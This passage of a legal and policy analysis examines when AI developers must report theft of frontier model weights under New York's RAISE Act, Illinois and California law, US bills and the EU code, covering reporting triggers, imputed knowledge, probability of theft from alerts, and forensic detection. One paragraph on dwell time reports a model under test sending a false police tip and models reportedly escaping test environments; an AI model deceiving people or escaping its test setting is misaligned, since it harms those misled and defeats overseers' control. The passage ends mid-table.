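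The SEC starts the clock when a company determines that an incident is material, rather than when it discovers the incident. A company that has just found an intruder often can't tell how much damage the intruder has done, and investors gain little from notices about incidents that turn out to be trivial. To keep companies from avoiding disclosure by never making the determination, an instruction to Item 1.05 requires them to make it "without unreasonable delay after discovery of the incident".

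This produces two periods. The first runs from discovery to the determination and has no fixed length, but it must be reasonable. The second is the four business days from the determination to the filing.

When it adopted the rule, the SEC gave examples of unreasonable delay, including a board committee that deliberately postpones its meeting on materiality past the time it normally takes to convene, and a company that changes its incident procedures to justify deciding later, for example by extending its deadline for assessing severity. The SEC also explained that a company may know enough to decide whether an incident is material before its investigation is complete, particularly when an intruder has taken large quantities of its most important data, a description that fits frontier model weights well.

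Under this standard, the committee in the example would have to explain the six days between the investigators' confirmation and its own decision. If its members could normally have met on Friday, waiting until Wednesday would probably be unreasonable.

The securities rule sets no number of days, so the regulator has to prove that a particular delay was unreasonable, probably long after the event. A company might reasonably take a week to estimate what a theft will cost its shareholders, but it needs much less time to decide whether someone has copied its weights. A determination trigger for weight theft therefore needs to allow less time than the securities rule does. New York, the only one of the six regimes to mention a determination, sets no limit on the time taken to reach it.

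### How New York came to have two triggers

When the legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, its 72-hour reporting deadline ran from when the developer learned of the incident or learned facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that it had occurred, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Neither trigger required the developer to make a determination.

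Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the bill with a text almost identical to California's. According to Route Fifty, her version allowed 15 days to report and covered only incidents that had definitely taken place. Legislators negotiated to restore the 72-hour window and the reference to reasonable belief, and Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, on condition that they amend it.

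The governor and the bill's sponsors described the agreed reporting trigger differently. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes the governor's approval memo, which gives developers 72 hours to report after "having made or reached the determination" that an incident has occurred. Her press release also mentioned only determination. In their announcement the same day, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), the sponsors mentioned only belief, saying that developers must report "any time they reasonably believe a safety incident has occurred".

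Legislators introduced the promised amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, in January 2026. It contained both triggers, joined by "or", and the governor signed the final version on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The most likely explanation is that each side got its own wording into the text. Nobody specified which trigger controls when they fall on different days.

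Summaries of the law have split along the same line. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, which the firm based on the December agreement, gives the deadline as 72 hours after determination. Gluck treats New York as having a reasonable-belief standard. (Gluck also lists a requirement of "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk, but that phrase comes from an earlier bill and is not in the enacted definition.)

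### Whether a New York developer may wait for its own determination

The enacted section, in the New York State Senate text, requires a report within 72 hours "from a determination" that an incident has occurred "or within" 72 hours of the developer's learning sufficient facts. In the example, the developer had sufficient facts by Thursday at the latest, so the deadline under the second trigger is Sunday or earlier. Counted from the committee's determination, the deadline is Saturday of the second week. The question is whether a developer that files on that Saturday has complied.

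Read literally, the reporting section may let a developer comply by meeting either of its two deadlines, even the later one. The legislature could have ruled this out by adding "whichever is earlier". Section 1428 of the same bill requires large developers to renew their registration every two years, when ownership of the model changes or when their information materially changes, "whichever occurs earlier". A developer's lawyer would ask why the reporting section lacks that phrase.

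But this reading would give the reasonable-belief trigger, which legislators bargained for, almost no practical effect. A developer normally has enough facts for a reasonable belief before it makes a formal determination. If it could always choose the later date, knowing those facts would never require it to report, and it could wait indefinitely because the law sets no deadline for the determination.

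If the clock starts at whichever trigger comes first, both triggers have a use. Sufficient facts start it in most cases, while a determination starts it when a developer decides on thinner evidence, perhaps as a precaution, that an incident has occurred. This reading also fits the legislature's finding in S. 8828 that reporting should keep public authorities "promptly informed" of risks to public safety.

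The governor's memo is the best evidence for the other side, but it isn't strong. It summarized an agreement that legislators had yet to put into a bill, and the governor later signed a text that includes reasonable belief. The memo also differs from the final text in another way. As Davis Wright Tremaine quotes it, the memo allowed a developer to describe the limits of its knowledge when reporting on a model that an unaffiliated party had modified. The enacted reporting section has no such provision.

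The better reading is therefore that the earlier trigger binds. No court has decided the point, because the law does not take effect until January 1, 2027, and a developer facing a penalty of up to $1 million could argue that judges should read an unclear penalty law in its favor. The new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules and could try to settle the matter by adopting the phrase the legislature left out. Attorney General Letitia James will enforce the law. She announced a dedicated AI unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

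The statute also refers to "a determination" without saying who makes it. The governor's memo is written as if the developer does. That reading is sensible, because a company can't meet a deadline that starts with a decision it hasn't heard about. But the words could also cover a conclusion by the police or an outside forensic firm. If investigators hired by the developer told it in writing that a critical safety incident had occurred, the company would struggle to argue that no determination existed until its executives met.

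Illinois avoids these problems because its legislators used New York's wording on reasonable belief but left out the determination. Both laws take effect on the same day, so a developer covered by both would gain little by delaying its report to New York. In the example, its report to Illinois would be due by Sunday at the latest. If it waited for the committee before reporting to New York, it would have to explain why Illinois officials had known about the theft for most of a week before New York's did.

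## How much evidence makes a belief reasonable, and whose knowledge counts

None of the AI reporting statutes or bills defines "reasonable belief" or "discover". The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) has sixteen definitions, including terms as ordinary as "property" and "person", but none for belief, discovery or determination. The Illinois General Assembly defined fifteen terms and also left out those three. The FRONTIER bill has twenty-two definitions and Moran's bill has seven, but neither defines belief.

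No regulator or court appears to have decided how much evidence of a weight breach makes a belief reasonable, or whose knowledge counts. The New York and Illinois duties have not yet begun. In California, officials have publicly discussed how serious the OpenAI incident was, but not when the company discovered it.

Federal officials could settle the question if Congress passed one of the bills. Moran's bill would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to issue guidelines on compliance. The FRONTIER bill would let an Under Secretary regulate the formats and procedures for reports, but that power may not extend to defining what triggers a report. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the rulemaking power as "narrow". For now, a developer's lawyers have to rely on older rules that use similar words.

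### How regulators explain similar words

The closest European explanation of when an organization is aware of a breach comes from data protection law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organization has 72 hours to report a personal data breach after becoming "aware" of it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, explained in guidelines updated in 2023 that an organization is aware once it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. The organization may investigate briefly after a warning or an alert, and the Board does not treat it as aware during that time. This investigation must begin as soon as possible, and a fuller one can follow the report.

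The Board's examples show that it sometimes expects little certainty. If an employee loses a USB stick of unencrypted data, the organization is aware of the breach when it realizes the stick is missing, even if it never learns whether anyone read the files. If a hacker demands a ransom, the organization is aware once it has checked its systems and confirmed the attack.

This guidance is most useful for interpreting the European Code of Practice, which also depends on when a company becomes "aware". It supports the view that a signatory can be aware of a theft before it has proof. However, the Board doesn't administer the AI Act, and it assumes that organizations have already met a separate GDPR duty to set up measures for detecting breaches. It is also unclear how well the guidance applies to the American laws, because "a reasonable degree of certainty" may require more evidence than a reasonable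 belief.

In the United States, the nearest match is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). It will require companies in sectors such as energy and health care to report major incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. In its proposed rule of April 2024, CISA declined to define reasonable belief because it thought this would depend on the facts of each incident. It did say that a company would often need some preliminary analysis first, for instance to rule out harmless causes, and that this should usually take "hours, not days". CISA expected technical experts to do this work, not executives.

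In the earlier example, an alert arrived on Monday morning and investigators confirmed the theft on Thursday. Under CISA's approach, the developer would probably have held a reasonable belief by Monday night or Tuesday, so its report would be due on Thursday or Friday instead of Sunday.

CISA's explanation of "reasonably believes" is still only a proposal. The agency missed an October 2025 deadline to finish the rule and sent a final version to the White House on October 1, 2026. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the rule was still pending there on November 10. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) described signs in CISA's June meetings of significant changes to the rule. The law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* notes that companies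 had commented on the reporting triggers, among other things, and that it is unclear how much CISA has changed. The phrase "reasonably believes" will remain because Congress wrote it into the statute, but CISA may change its explanation of the phrase.

If the explanation survives, it will fit Moran's bill best, because both texts depend on what a company actually believes. It will fit the more objective triggers in New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER bill less well, because a developer that already had strong evidence could not delay those deadlines by analyzing it slowly.

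The European Commission's draft guidance on serious AI incidents, published in September 2025, has limited relevance here because it explains Article 73 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring and medicine, and not general-purpose models as such. The wording of Article 73 is more helpful because it shows that the Act can require a report before anyone has proved the cause. A provider must report immediately after establishing a causal link between its system and a serious incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and in any case within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident.

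### One alert, then a second piece of evidence

None of these explanations defines reasonable belief numerically. A simple calculation shows why a single alert may not be enough to make a belief reasonable, and how quickly that can change.

Suppose a developer's monitoring system checks every large transfer out of its weight storage, and 1 transfer in 1,000 is a theft. The system raises an alert for 90% of thefts and 2% of innocent transfers. (These figures are invented.) In 100,000 transfers there would be 100 thefts, and 90 of them would raise an alert. Another 1,998 alerts would come from the 99,900 innocent transfers. The developer's analysts would receive 2,088 alerts in total, so the chance that any one alert was a theft would be 90 ÷ 2,088, or about 4%.

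The alert is still strong evidence. It is 45 times more likely to appear when a transfer is a theft than when it isn't (90% ÷ 2%), so it multiplies the odds of theft by 45. The chance of theft remains low only because thefts are so rare.

Suppose an analyst finds that the engineer whose account made the transfer was on a flight without internet access at the time. If this evidence is 50 times more likely when the transfer is a theft than when it isn't, it multiplies the odds of theft by 50. The odds rise from 90 to 1,998 after the alert, or about 0.045 to 1, to about 2.25 to 1, which is a 69% chance of theft.

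Multiplying in this way works only if the alert and the travel evidence are independent, and they might not be. An automated backup running under the engineer's account would both set off the alert and explain the activity during her flight. If, after allowing for backups, the travel evidence was only 5 times more likely with a theft than without one, the chance of theft would be 18%.

The starting figure, the share of transfers that are thefts, also matters a great deal. The table changes only this share.

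| Share of large transfers that are thefts | Chance of theft after the alert | Chance after the alert and the travel evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 69% |
| 1 in 100 | 31% | 96% |

No developer can know this share precisely, and one facing a penalty would have reason to argue that it was tiny. A recent warning from an intelligence agency that hackers were targeting the company would make that argument much harder to defend.

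### Where reasonable belief begins

The difficult cases lie between 4% and 69%. At 4%, the analyst has good reason to investigate but little reason to believe that a theft has happened. At 69%, theft is more likely than not, and the developer would struggle to call that belief unreasonable.

Courts dealing with police searches have not always required a probability above 50% for a belief to be reasonable. In *George v Rockett* (1990), the High Court of Australia held that a belief needs stronger grounds than a suspicion, but that those grounds need not show that the thing believed is more likely than not. Four justices of the US Supreme Court took a similar view of probable cause in *Texas v. Brown* (1983). Neither case controls how a judge would read an AI statute, but they suggest that a developer that sees a 40% chance its weights were stolen shouldn't assume it has no duty to report.

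In New York and Illinois, the harm condition makes the threshold harder to reach. If the developer thought there was a 69% chance of theft and a 10% chance that such a theft had already hurt someone, the chance of a reportable incident would be only about 7%. The FRONTIER bill has no such condition, so the relevant figure under that bill is 69%.

Under Moran's bill, the first alert might be enough to require a report. The bill doesn't specify how strong the evidence of exfiltration must be, and the alert is certainly evidence, since it is 45 times more likely if there is a theft than if there isn't. But if the developer reported every alert, the Secretary of Commerce would receive about 22 false reports for each real one, so the Secretary would probably use the guidelines to require stronger evidence.

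### Whether the gravity of the loss should lower the threshold

A possible weight theft arguably warrants reporting on weaker evidence than a possible theft of office laptops. Let *p* be the chance of a real theft, *B* the benefit of reporting a real one promptly, and *C* the harm from a false report. Reporting is worthwhile on average when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*). If reporting a real theft does 20 times as much good as a false report does harm, the threshold is 1 in 21, or just under 5%. The alert alone would fall just short of that threshold. If the ratio is 50, the threshold falls to about 2% and the developer should report every alert. A ratio of 50 doesn't seem too high for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

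The weakness of this argument is that each false report does more harm as the number of reports grows, because officials stop reading them carefully. Suppose the travel evidence turns up in half of thefts and 1% of innocent transfers, which gives the same 50-to-1 ratio. If the developer reported only transfers with both the alert and the travel evidence, the agency would receive 65 reports, 45 of them real. If it reported every alert, the agency would receive 2,088, 90 of them real. The stricter policy misses half of the real thefts that raised an alert, at least until other evidence appears, but a small office could investigate 65 reports properly.

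The wording of the laws also suggests that the threshold should not be lower for more serious incidents. A developer must have reason to believe that an incident has occurred, and severe consequences do not make an incident more likely to have occurred. However, judges have occasionally left open the possibility that a grave enough danger could justify acting on weaker evidence. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the US Supreme Court held that an anonymous tip about a gun did not justify a search, but it did not decide whether a tip about a bomb might.

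The seriousness of weight theft is a better reason to investigate quickly than to lower the standard of belief. Checking where the engineer was may take an hour, and the answer could raise the estimated chance of theft from 4% to 69%. A developer that delayed this check for a week would be much harder to defend than one that didn't report a 4% chance of theft. Legislators who want reports on weaker evidence can require them whenever a developer "suspects" a theft, a word already used in the European code.

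### Whose knowledge is the company's

A company can learn something only through people, so the law needs a rule for whose knowledge counts as the company's. In the United States the general rule is imputation, which treats what an employee or other agent knows as known to the company. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the case law, sets out the usual test. A company has notice of a fact if an agent knows it or has reason to know it, and the fact is material to that agent's duties.

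An analyst whose job is to review security alerts clearly meets this test, so the company has notice of what the analyst finds even if the analyst doesn't tell a manager. A salesperson who hears a rumor about stolen weights at a conference probably does not meet it, unless company policy requires all staff to pass such rumors on.

As an exception, a company is not treated as knowing what an agent knows when the agent acts against it for their own ends. Otherwise, an engineer who stole the weights would start the company's reporting clock at the moment of the theft, when nobody else knew about it.

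Whether a contractor's knowledge counts depends on its relationship to the developer. An outside firm that monitors the developer's systems is likely to be its agent if it acts on the developer's behalf and under its control, so the reporting period could start when the firm's night shift recognizes a theft. A cloud company that hosts the weights is more likely to be an independent supplier, so its knowledge would normally count only when it told the developer.

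The state reporting duty falls on the developer, not on its cloud host, so a host might know for weeks that someone had copied the files without the developer's reporting period starting. The GDPR addresses the equivalent problem by requiring a company that processes data for another to notify the other company of a breach without undue delay. A frontier developer would have to write a similar requirement into its hosting contract.

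Companies would find little support in the general rule or CISA's proposal for counting only what their lawyers and executives know. CISA expects technical experts to form the belief. Sending an investigation through the legal department wouldn't help much either, because the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) that lawyer-client privilege protects communications but not the underlying facts. Among the AI rules, only New York's "determination" trigger plausibly requires a decision by senior staff.

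Knowledge can also be split between people. Suppose a security engineer knows that someone stole the weights, and a colleague in another department knows that a model with identical quirks gave instructions that led to a death. Neither has enough facts to believe that the theft caused the death, but together they might. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals and approved a jury instruction that treated the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew. Other courts have been more cautious. In 2010, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to combine several employees' innocent knowledge to show that a contractor had knowingly submitted false claims.

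The question matters most in the three states, because their harm condition makes it likely that knowledge will be split among employees. The phrase "learning facts sufficient" fits the Bank of New England approach fairly well, since it requires knowledge of facts, not bad intent. Still, imputation is a general rule that courts adapt to each statute, and no court has yet applied it to an AI reporting law.

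A regulator can hold a company responsible for internal delays in reporting a breach, as Ireland's Data Protection Commission did with Twitter. In late December 2018, someone reported through Twitter's bug bounty program that a bug had made some users' protected tweets public. Staff at the American parent company had assessed the problem by January 3, 2019, but failed to follow their own procedure for bringing in the data protection officer, who heard about it on January 7. The Irish subsidiary, which was legally responsible for European users' data, notified the Commission the next day. In December 2020 the Commission fined the subsidiary €450,000 for late notification and inadequate records, finding that it should have been aware of the breach by January 3 at the latest.

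The finding is notable because the GDPR starts its deadline when an organization becomes aware of a breach and doesn't mention when it ought to have become aware. A European regulator could apply the finding's reasoning to a signatory of the AI code whose staff failed to pass on news of a theft.

### What reasonable diligence would have revealed

Under the breach notification rule of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a hospital or insurer discovers a breach on the first day that it knows of it, or would have known "by exercising reasonable diligence". The second test is known as constructive knowledge, which means the law treats an organization as knowing what it would have learned with reasonable care. The rule counts what any employee or agent, other than the person who committed the breach, knew or should have known.

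Reasonable diligence means the care that a sensible business would take to comply with the law in similar circumstances. If hackers erased their traces so well that a careful hospital would have missed them for six months, the 60-day limit for notifying patients starts after those six months. It starts in the first week if the hospital ignored obvious signs then.

The health rule also puts the burden of proof on the organization. Once someone has accessed patient data without permission, the law presumes a reportable breach unless the organization can show a low probability that the data were compromised. A similar presumption would help with model weights, because investigators may be certain that an intruder opened the storage but unable to tell whether the intruder copied anything. The developer would then have to treat the weights as stolen unless it could show that theft was unlikely.

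None of the AI reporting laws has equivalent wording on diligence. California's reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, refers only to "discovering" an incident. The health rule uses the same verb, but it covers what an organization should have known only because its drafters added words saying so. California's law has no such words, though a lawyer could still cite the shared verb to argue for the same reading.

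### Three cases of missed theft

The difference between actual and constructive knowledge is easiest to see when a developer overlooks a theft. The table shows whether the reporting clock would have started in three such cases. It assumes that the theft is reportable, including, for the three states, that the developer already had any necessary evidence of injury. The last column shows what would happen if an AI law adopted the health privacy standard.

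| Case | California | New York, Illinois, FRONTIER bill | AI Incident Reporting bill | EU Code | Health privacy standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst wrongly closes an alert | Probably not | Only if the analyst had seen sufficient facts | Possibly, since the alert is itself evidence | Uncertain | Yes, if a careful analyst would have found the theft |
| Nobody reads a credible outside warning | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Uncertain | Yes, once a careful company would have read and checked it |
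| The developer keeps no logs | No | No | No | Probably not | Possibly, but the date would be hard to prove |

The first case depends largely on what the analyst had seen before closing the alert. If the analyst knew about both the alert and the engineer's flight, the developer had learned facts that pointed to theft, and the analyst's mistaken conclusion would not keep the reporting deadline from running in New York or Illinois. If the analyst saw only the alert and never checked where the engineer was, the developer had learned of a 4% chance. Checking would have taken an hour, but the laws refer to facts the developer learns, not those it could easily have learned.

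In the second case, a security researcher finds part of the model on a criminal forum and emails a sample to the developer's published security address. Nobody opens the message for three weeks. In ordinary agency law, a message sent to an address that a company provides for such messages may count as notice even if nobody reads it. A state attorney general could use that principle, but the word "learning" suggests that someone has to take in the information. Signatories to the European code commit to helping outsiders report incidents to them, so leaving the inbox unread could breach that commitment even if the five-day reporting period had not started.

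The researcher could also tell the state directly, since all three states accept reports from the public. Officials could then contact the developer, which would find it hard to claim ignorance. But the agencies must review developers' reports, while they only "may" review the public's, so the warning could go unread there too.

In the third case, the developer doesn't record who opens its weight files, so it has no logs that could show a breach. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but the test is demanding. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A developer that deleted its logs after hearing about an intruder might meet that test, but one that had never paid for logging probably wouldn't.

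Other duties may apply to a developer that keeps no logs. If a large developer's safety framework promised to log access to weights, failing to keep those logs would be a violation under the New York penalty section reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, even if no theft occurred. From 2028, large developers in Illinois must also hire independent auditors. The auditors' reports must include a detailed assessment of internal controls, so an auditor could notice the missing logs years before anyone noticed a theft.

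These duties have large gaps. A company that made no clear promise about logging would have broken none of them. The framework and audit requirements also don't apply to smaller developers, whose models might be just as dangerous.

### Whether AI laws should include a "should have known" standard

The main argument for adding constructive knowledge is that it would give developers less reason to avoid looking for breaches. Under the health privacy standard, a developer that skimped on monitoring would gain no extra time to report, because its deadline would run from when a careful developer would have found the theft.

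The standard would also make enforcement easier, because a regulator could compare the company's conduct with ordinary practice, as courts do in negligence cases. The regulator would no longer need to establish what an analyst believed on a particular night or how much of a warning someone had read.

The strongest objection is that a developer could miss the deadline before knowing that it had one. Suppose a careful company would have found a theft on day 3, making a 72-hour report due on day 6, but the developer found it only on day 30. Even if it reported that day, it would be 24 days late and could be fined up to $24 million under the FRONTIER bill's daily penalties. The developer would have a strong reason to say nothing, or to investigate in a way that never established when it should have noticed. The law could therefore discourage late reports, which are still useful because a stolen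 copy remains dangerous.

The health rule softens this problem with a 60-day limit, so an organization that was a few days slow can probably still report in time. A 72-hour deadline leaves much less room for delay. The health rule also has lower penalties for violations that the organization did not know about and could not reasonably have discovered.

The standard would also worsen the problem of hindsight. A court would have to decide what a reasonable analyst would have done on an ordinary day with one of the 2,088 alerts in the probability example, about 96% of which were false. There is no settled practice yet for protecting frontier weights, so expert witnesses could disagree widely about what reasonable diligence required.

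A better approach would separate late reporting from poor detection. The 72-hour clock would start when anyone with security duties, including an outside monitoring firm, learned enough facts to support a reasonable belief that weights had been stolen. A separate rule would require developers to log access to weights, check serious alerts within a fixed time and read messages sent to their security address. A developer that broke this rule could face a penalty, but it would still have the full 72 hours to report a theft once it found it, so it would have less reason to hide a late discovery.

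Constructive knowledge could still have a limited role where the neglect was extreme, such as when a developer left a credible warning unread for three weeks. Moran's bill would help keep the penalty proportionate by requiring the Secretary to consider the developer's culpability and any good-faith effort to comply when setting a fine. The Secretary could then fine a developer less for misjudging one alert among thousands than for never checking for warnings.

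## How weight theft is detected and what investigators can establish

To establish that a model's weights were stolen, investigators rely mainly on the developer's own computer records, such as who logged in, which files an account opened and how much data left the network. Investigators can often show that an intruder reached the weights well before they can show that the intruder copied them, and sometimes they can never show the copying. Whether access alone starts the reporting deadline can therefore determine when, or even whether, the developer has to report.

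### From an alert to a recovered copy

An investigation usually begins when a monitoring program flags an odd login or a large transfer, an employee notices something wrong, or an outsider sends a warning. At this point the developer has a single unusual fact and hasn't looked for an innocent explanation. Theft can still be unlikely after one alert, as the earlier probability example showed, so one alert will rarely satisfy a reasonable-belief trigger. It might be enough under Moran's AI Incident Reporting bill, because the bill covers "evidence" of exfiltration.

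Even a weak alert needs a quick response. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report*, an annual summary of the break-ins that Google's incident-response business investigates, describes criminal groups that specialize in getting into networks and then pass the access to a second group. The median time before the second group had access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. An analyst who leaves a minor malware alert until morning may by then be facing a much more capable intruder.

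Triage is the first check of whether an alert is real. The analyst compares the alert with scheduled backups, recently approved changes and the account owner's movements. If the owner is asleep or the backup schedule is out of date, the analyst has to wait or guess. Triage can give the analyst a reasonable belief that something is wrong, but the reporting rules require a reasonable belief about the weights in particular.

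Investigators confirm an intrusion when they find something with no innocent explanation, such as malicious software on a server. At that point they often don't know how the intruder got in or what else they accessed. Breaking into a developer's email system isn't a weight breach under any of the six regimes. Under Moran's bill, it could be part of an attempted theft if the intruder had a credible prospect of obtaining the weights. That would depend on how well the developer had separated weight storage from the rest of its network.

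Investigators can next establish that the intruder reached the weight storage. A storage system's access log can list the account, the files, the time and the number of bytes read. For an outside intruder, this finding usually matters most, because unauthorized access is itself a weight breach. The FRONTIER bill's 72-hour reporting period would start by this point at the latest, as would the European code's five-day period if the breach was serious.

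Copying is harder to establish than access because a computer has to read the weights to run the model. The storage log may look the same whether a machine is loading the model to answer users' questions or preparing to send the files abroad. Investigators compare the time and size of the read with records of outgoing traffic, and search the machines in between for leftover files. If the traffic was encrypted, as most internet traffic is, the network records may show only its destination and size.

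A copy found outside the developer's systems is the strongest evidence. Police might seize one, or a researcher might find one on a criminal forum. Investigators can compute a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, and compare it with the hash of the original. A match shows that the files are identical. If someone has retrained or converted the copy, the hashes will differ and investigators have to compare the parameters instead.

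A recovered copy also narrows down the date of the theft. Developers save many versions of a model during training, so a copy identical to the version saved on March 3 can't have been stolen before March 3. But investigators can't tell from the copy whether the thief took it from the developer, a cloud host or a partner that held the weights legitimately.

The table shows what investigators can establish at each stage. In California, New York and Illinois, the developer would also need to know, or have reason to believe, that the breach had caused death or injury. The table leaves out New York's "determination", which a developer could make at any stage.

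| Stage | Typical evidence | What may be missing | Trigger it could satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | One unusual login, file read or transfer; an outside warning | Any check for an innocent cause | Usually none; possibly the trigger in Moran's bill |
| Triage | Backup schedules, approved changes, the account owner's explanation | Replies from staff; accurate schedules | Reasonable belief, if the facts point to the weights |
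| Confirmed intrusion | Malicious software; a login that the account's owner denies | Where else the intruder went | The trigger in Moran's bill, if the intruder had a credible prospect of obtaining the weights |
| Confirmed access to weight storage | Log entries for the account, files and bytes read | Who was using the account; whether data left | Reasonable belief, awareness and discovery, if the access was unauthorized |
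| Evidence of copying | Outgoing traffic that matches the read in time and size | The content of the traffic; whether the copy is complete | The same triggers, even if the thief had permission to open the files |
| Copy recovered outside | A matching hash or matching parameters | The date, route and source of the copy | The same triggers, even if the developer had noticed nothing |

A developer may also go through these stages in reverse. If it first learns of a theft from a researcher who found its model online, it has the strongest evidence on the first day and then has to work out how the theft happened.

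### How long intruders go unnoticed, and who finds them

Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and the discovery of the intrusion. In the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 days in 2024. The median was 122 days both for espionage cases and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities and so start with valid accounts.

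Almost half of the victims first heard about the intrusion from someone else.

| Who first alerted the victim | All cases, 2025 | Ransomware cases, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's own staff or systems | 52% | 41% |
| An outside party | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% |

Ransomware groups tell their victims because they want to be paid. A thief who plans to run a stolen model has no such reason, so the figures for all cases probably overstate how often the attacker would reveal a weight theft. Ransomware made up 13% of the cases. Excluding those cases, the share of victims who learned of the breach from an outside party rises to about 37%.

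Outside warnings also tended to come later, after a median dwell time of 25 days, compared with nine days when the victim found the intrusion itself.

All of this time passes before a clock based on discovery or belief can start. If a developer discovered a theft at the overall median and used its full 72 hours, the government would receive the report 17 days after the intruder got in. At the espionage median, it would receive the report after 125 days. (The theft itself may come much later than the entry, so the delay since the theft could be shorter.)

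These figures may not represent AI developers. They come from Mandiant's investigations of targeted attacks in 2025, which took more than 500,000 hours. The victims came from more than 16 industries, most often high tech, and Mandiant gives no separate figure for AI companies. Investigators found data theft in only 40% of cases. The sample also leaves out breaches that companies handled without hiring Mandiant and intrusions that nobody has found yet, some of which have presumably lasted a long time.

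A frontier developer can afford more security staff than the typical victim, which should shorten dwell time, but it is also a more likely target for foreign intelligence services, whose intrusions last longest. For theft by a foreign state, 122 days is a better estimate of dwell time than 14, though still a rough one.

Recent incidents give some reason to doubt that AI companies notice problems quickly. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) reports that an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) reports that many researchers at frontier companies think models may have escaped from test environments hundreds or even thousands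 of times over the summer. Neither case involved stolen weights, and developers presumably watch their weight storage more closely than their test environments. Still, a developer that is slow to notice a message its own model sent to the police might also be slow to notice an intruder who is trying to stay hidden.

Inadequate monitoring is also a problem outside AI companies. The US National Security Agency's *Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene* (2026), written mainly for defense networks, lists it among the persistent weaknesses that the agency's own teams find.

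### Why copying is hard to confirm

Many companies delete their logs on a schedule to save storage. Mandiant treats 90 days as the standard retention period and considers it too short. It found an average dwell time of 393 days in cases involving BRICKSTORM, malware that gives intruders a hidden way back into a network. A company that keeps logs for 90 days and discovers such an intrusion on day 393 has lost the records of the first 303 days. At the 122-day median for espionage, it would have lost the first 32 days, which probably include the intruder's entry. At the overall median of 14 days, it would have lost nothing, provided it stopped the automatic deletion in time.

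Intruders sometimes destroy records too. According to Mandiant, this can make it nearly impossible to work out when data left, and victims may then have to assume and disclose the worst case. Mandiant presents this as a risk to the victim's reputation. For model weights, assuming the worst is arguably the right policy, because a developer that wrongly assumes its weights are safe can't recall them.

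Developers also constantly send their weights to new data centers, cloud hosts and backup systems, and every group of machines that runs the model has to load a copy. If a developer installed a one-terabyte model on 1,000 groups of machines in a week, its storage logs would list 1,000 terabytes of legitimate reads. A thief's copy would add 0.1%. An investigator six months later would need a record of which transfers the developer had approved, or the theft might look like another installation.

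Theft by insiders is the hardest to detect. An engineer who works on the model has permission to open the weights, so the access log shows an approved person opening files the job requires. Only the destination of the data, or the reason for moving it, would distinguish theft from normal work.

If an engineer had permission to open the weight files, the developer may have no unauthorized access to report, and the duty to report would depend on evidence of copying. A regulator could argue that the permission covered only work purposes. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which concerned a police officer who took money to search a license plate database. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access under the federal computer crime law, because he was entitled to use the database. That decision doesn't control how courts will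 read the AI laws, but a developer's lawyers would cite it.

Investigators can't always rely on the amount of data that left to establish what was taken, because a compressed copy is smaller than the original and an intruder may have taken only part of the model before losing access. A partial copy usually won't run, but a thief might return for the rest.

California's law and Moran's bill treat a partial copy differently. The law defines a weight as a single numerical parameter, so stealing only some of the parameters plausibly counts as a weight breach. Moran's bill defines weights as the values sufficient to reproduce or operate the model, so a tenth of the file might fall outside the definition. In that case, the developer would probably have to report an attempted theft. It is also unclear whether a theft counts as a weight breach when the thief takes encrypted files but not the key.

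Because of these gaps, the value of a statement that investigators "found no evidence of copying" depends on which records the developer kept. If it has complete records of outgoing traffic for the whole intrusion, the statement is reassuring. If it deleted most of those records, investigators would have found nothing whether or not a theft took place. A useful report to a government would therefore say which logs the investigators examined and which dates those logs covered, but none of the three state laws requires this.

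### How long a copy takes to leave

The time needed to copy a file is its size in bits divided by the connection speed. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so copying it takes 80,000 seconds (about 22 hours) at 100 megabits a second, or 8 million seconds (about 93 days) at 1 megabit a second.

The table adds a faster connection and a two-terabyte file, the size of the trillion-parameter model mentioned earlier. It assumes a constant speed and no compression.

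| Speed | One terabyte | Two terabytes | Share of one terabyte copied in 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
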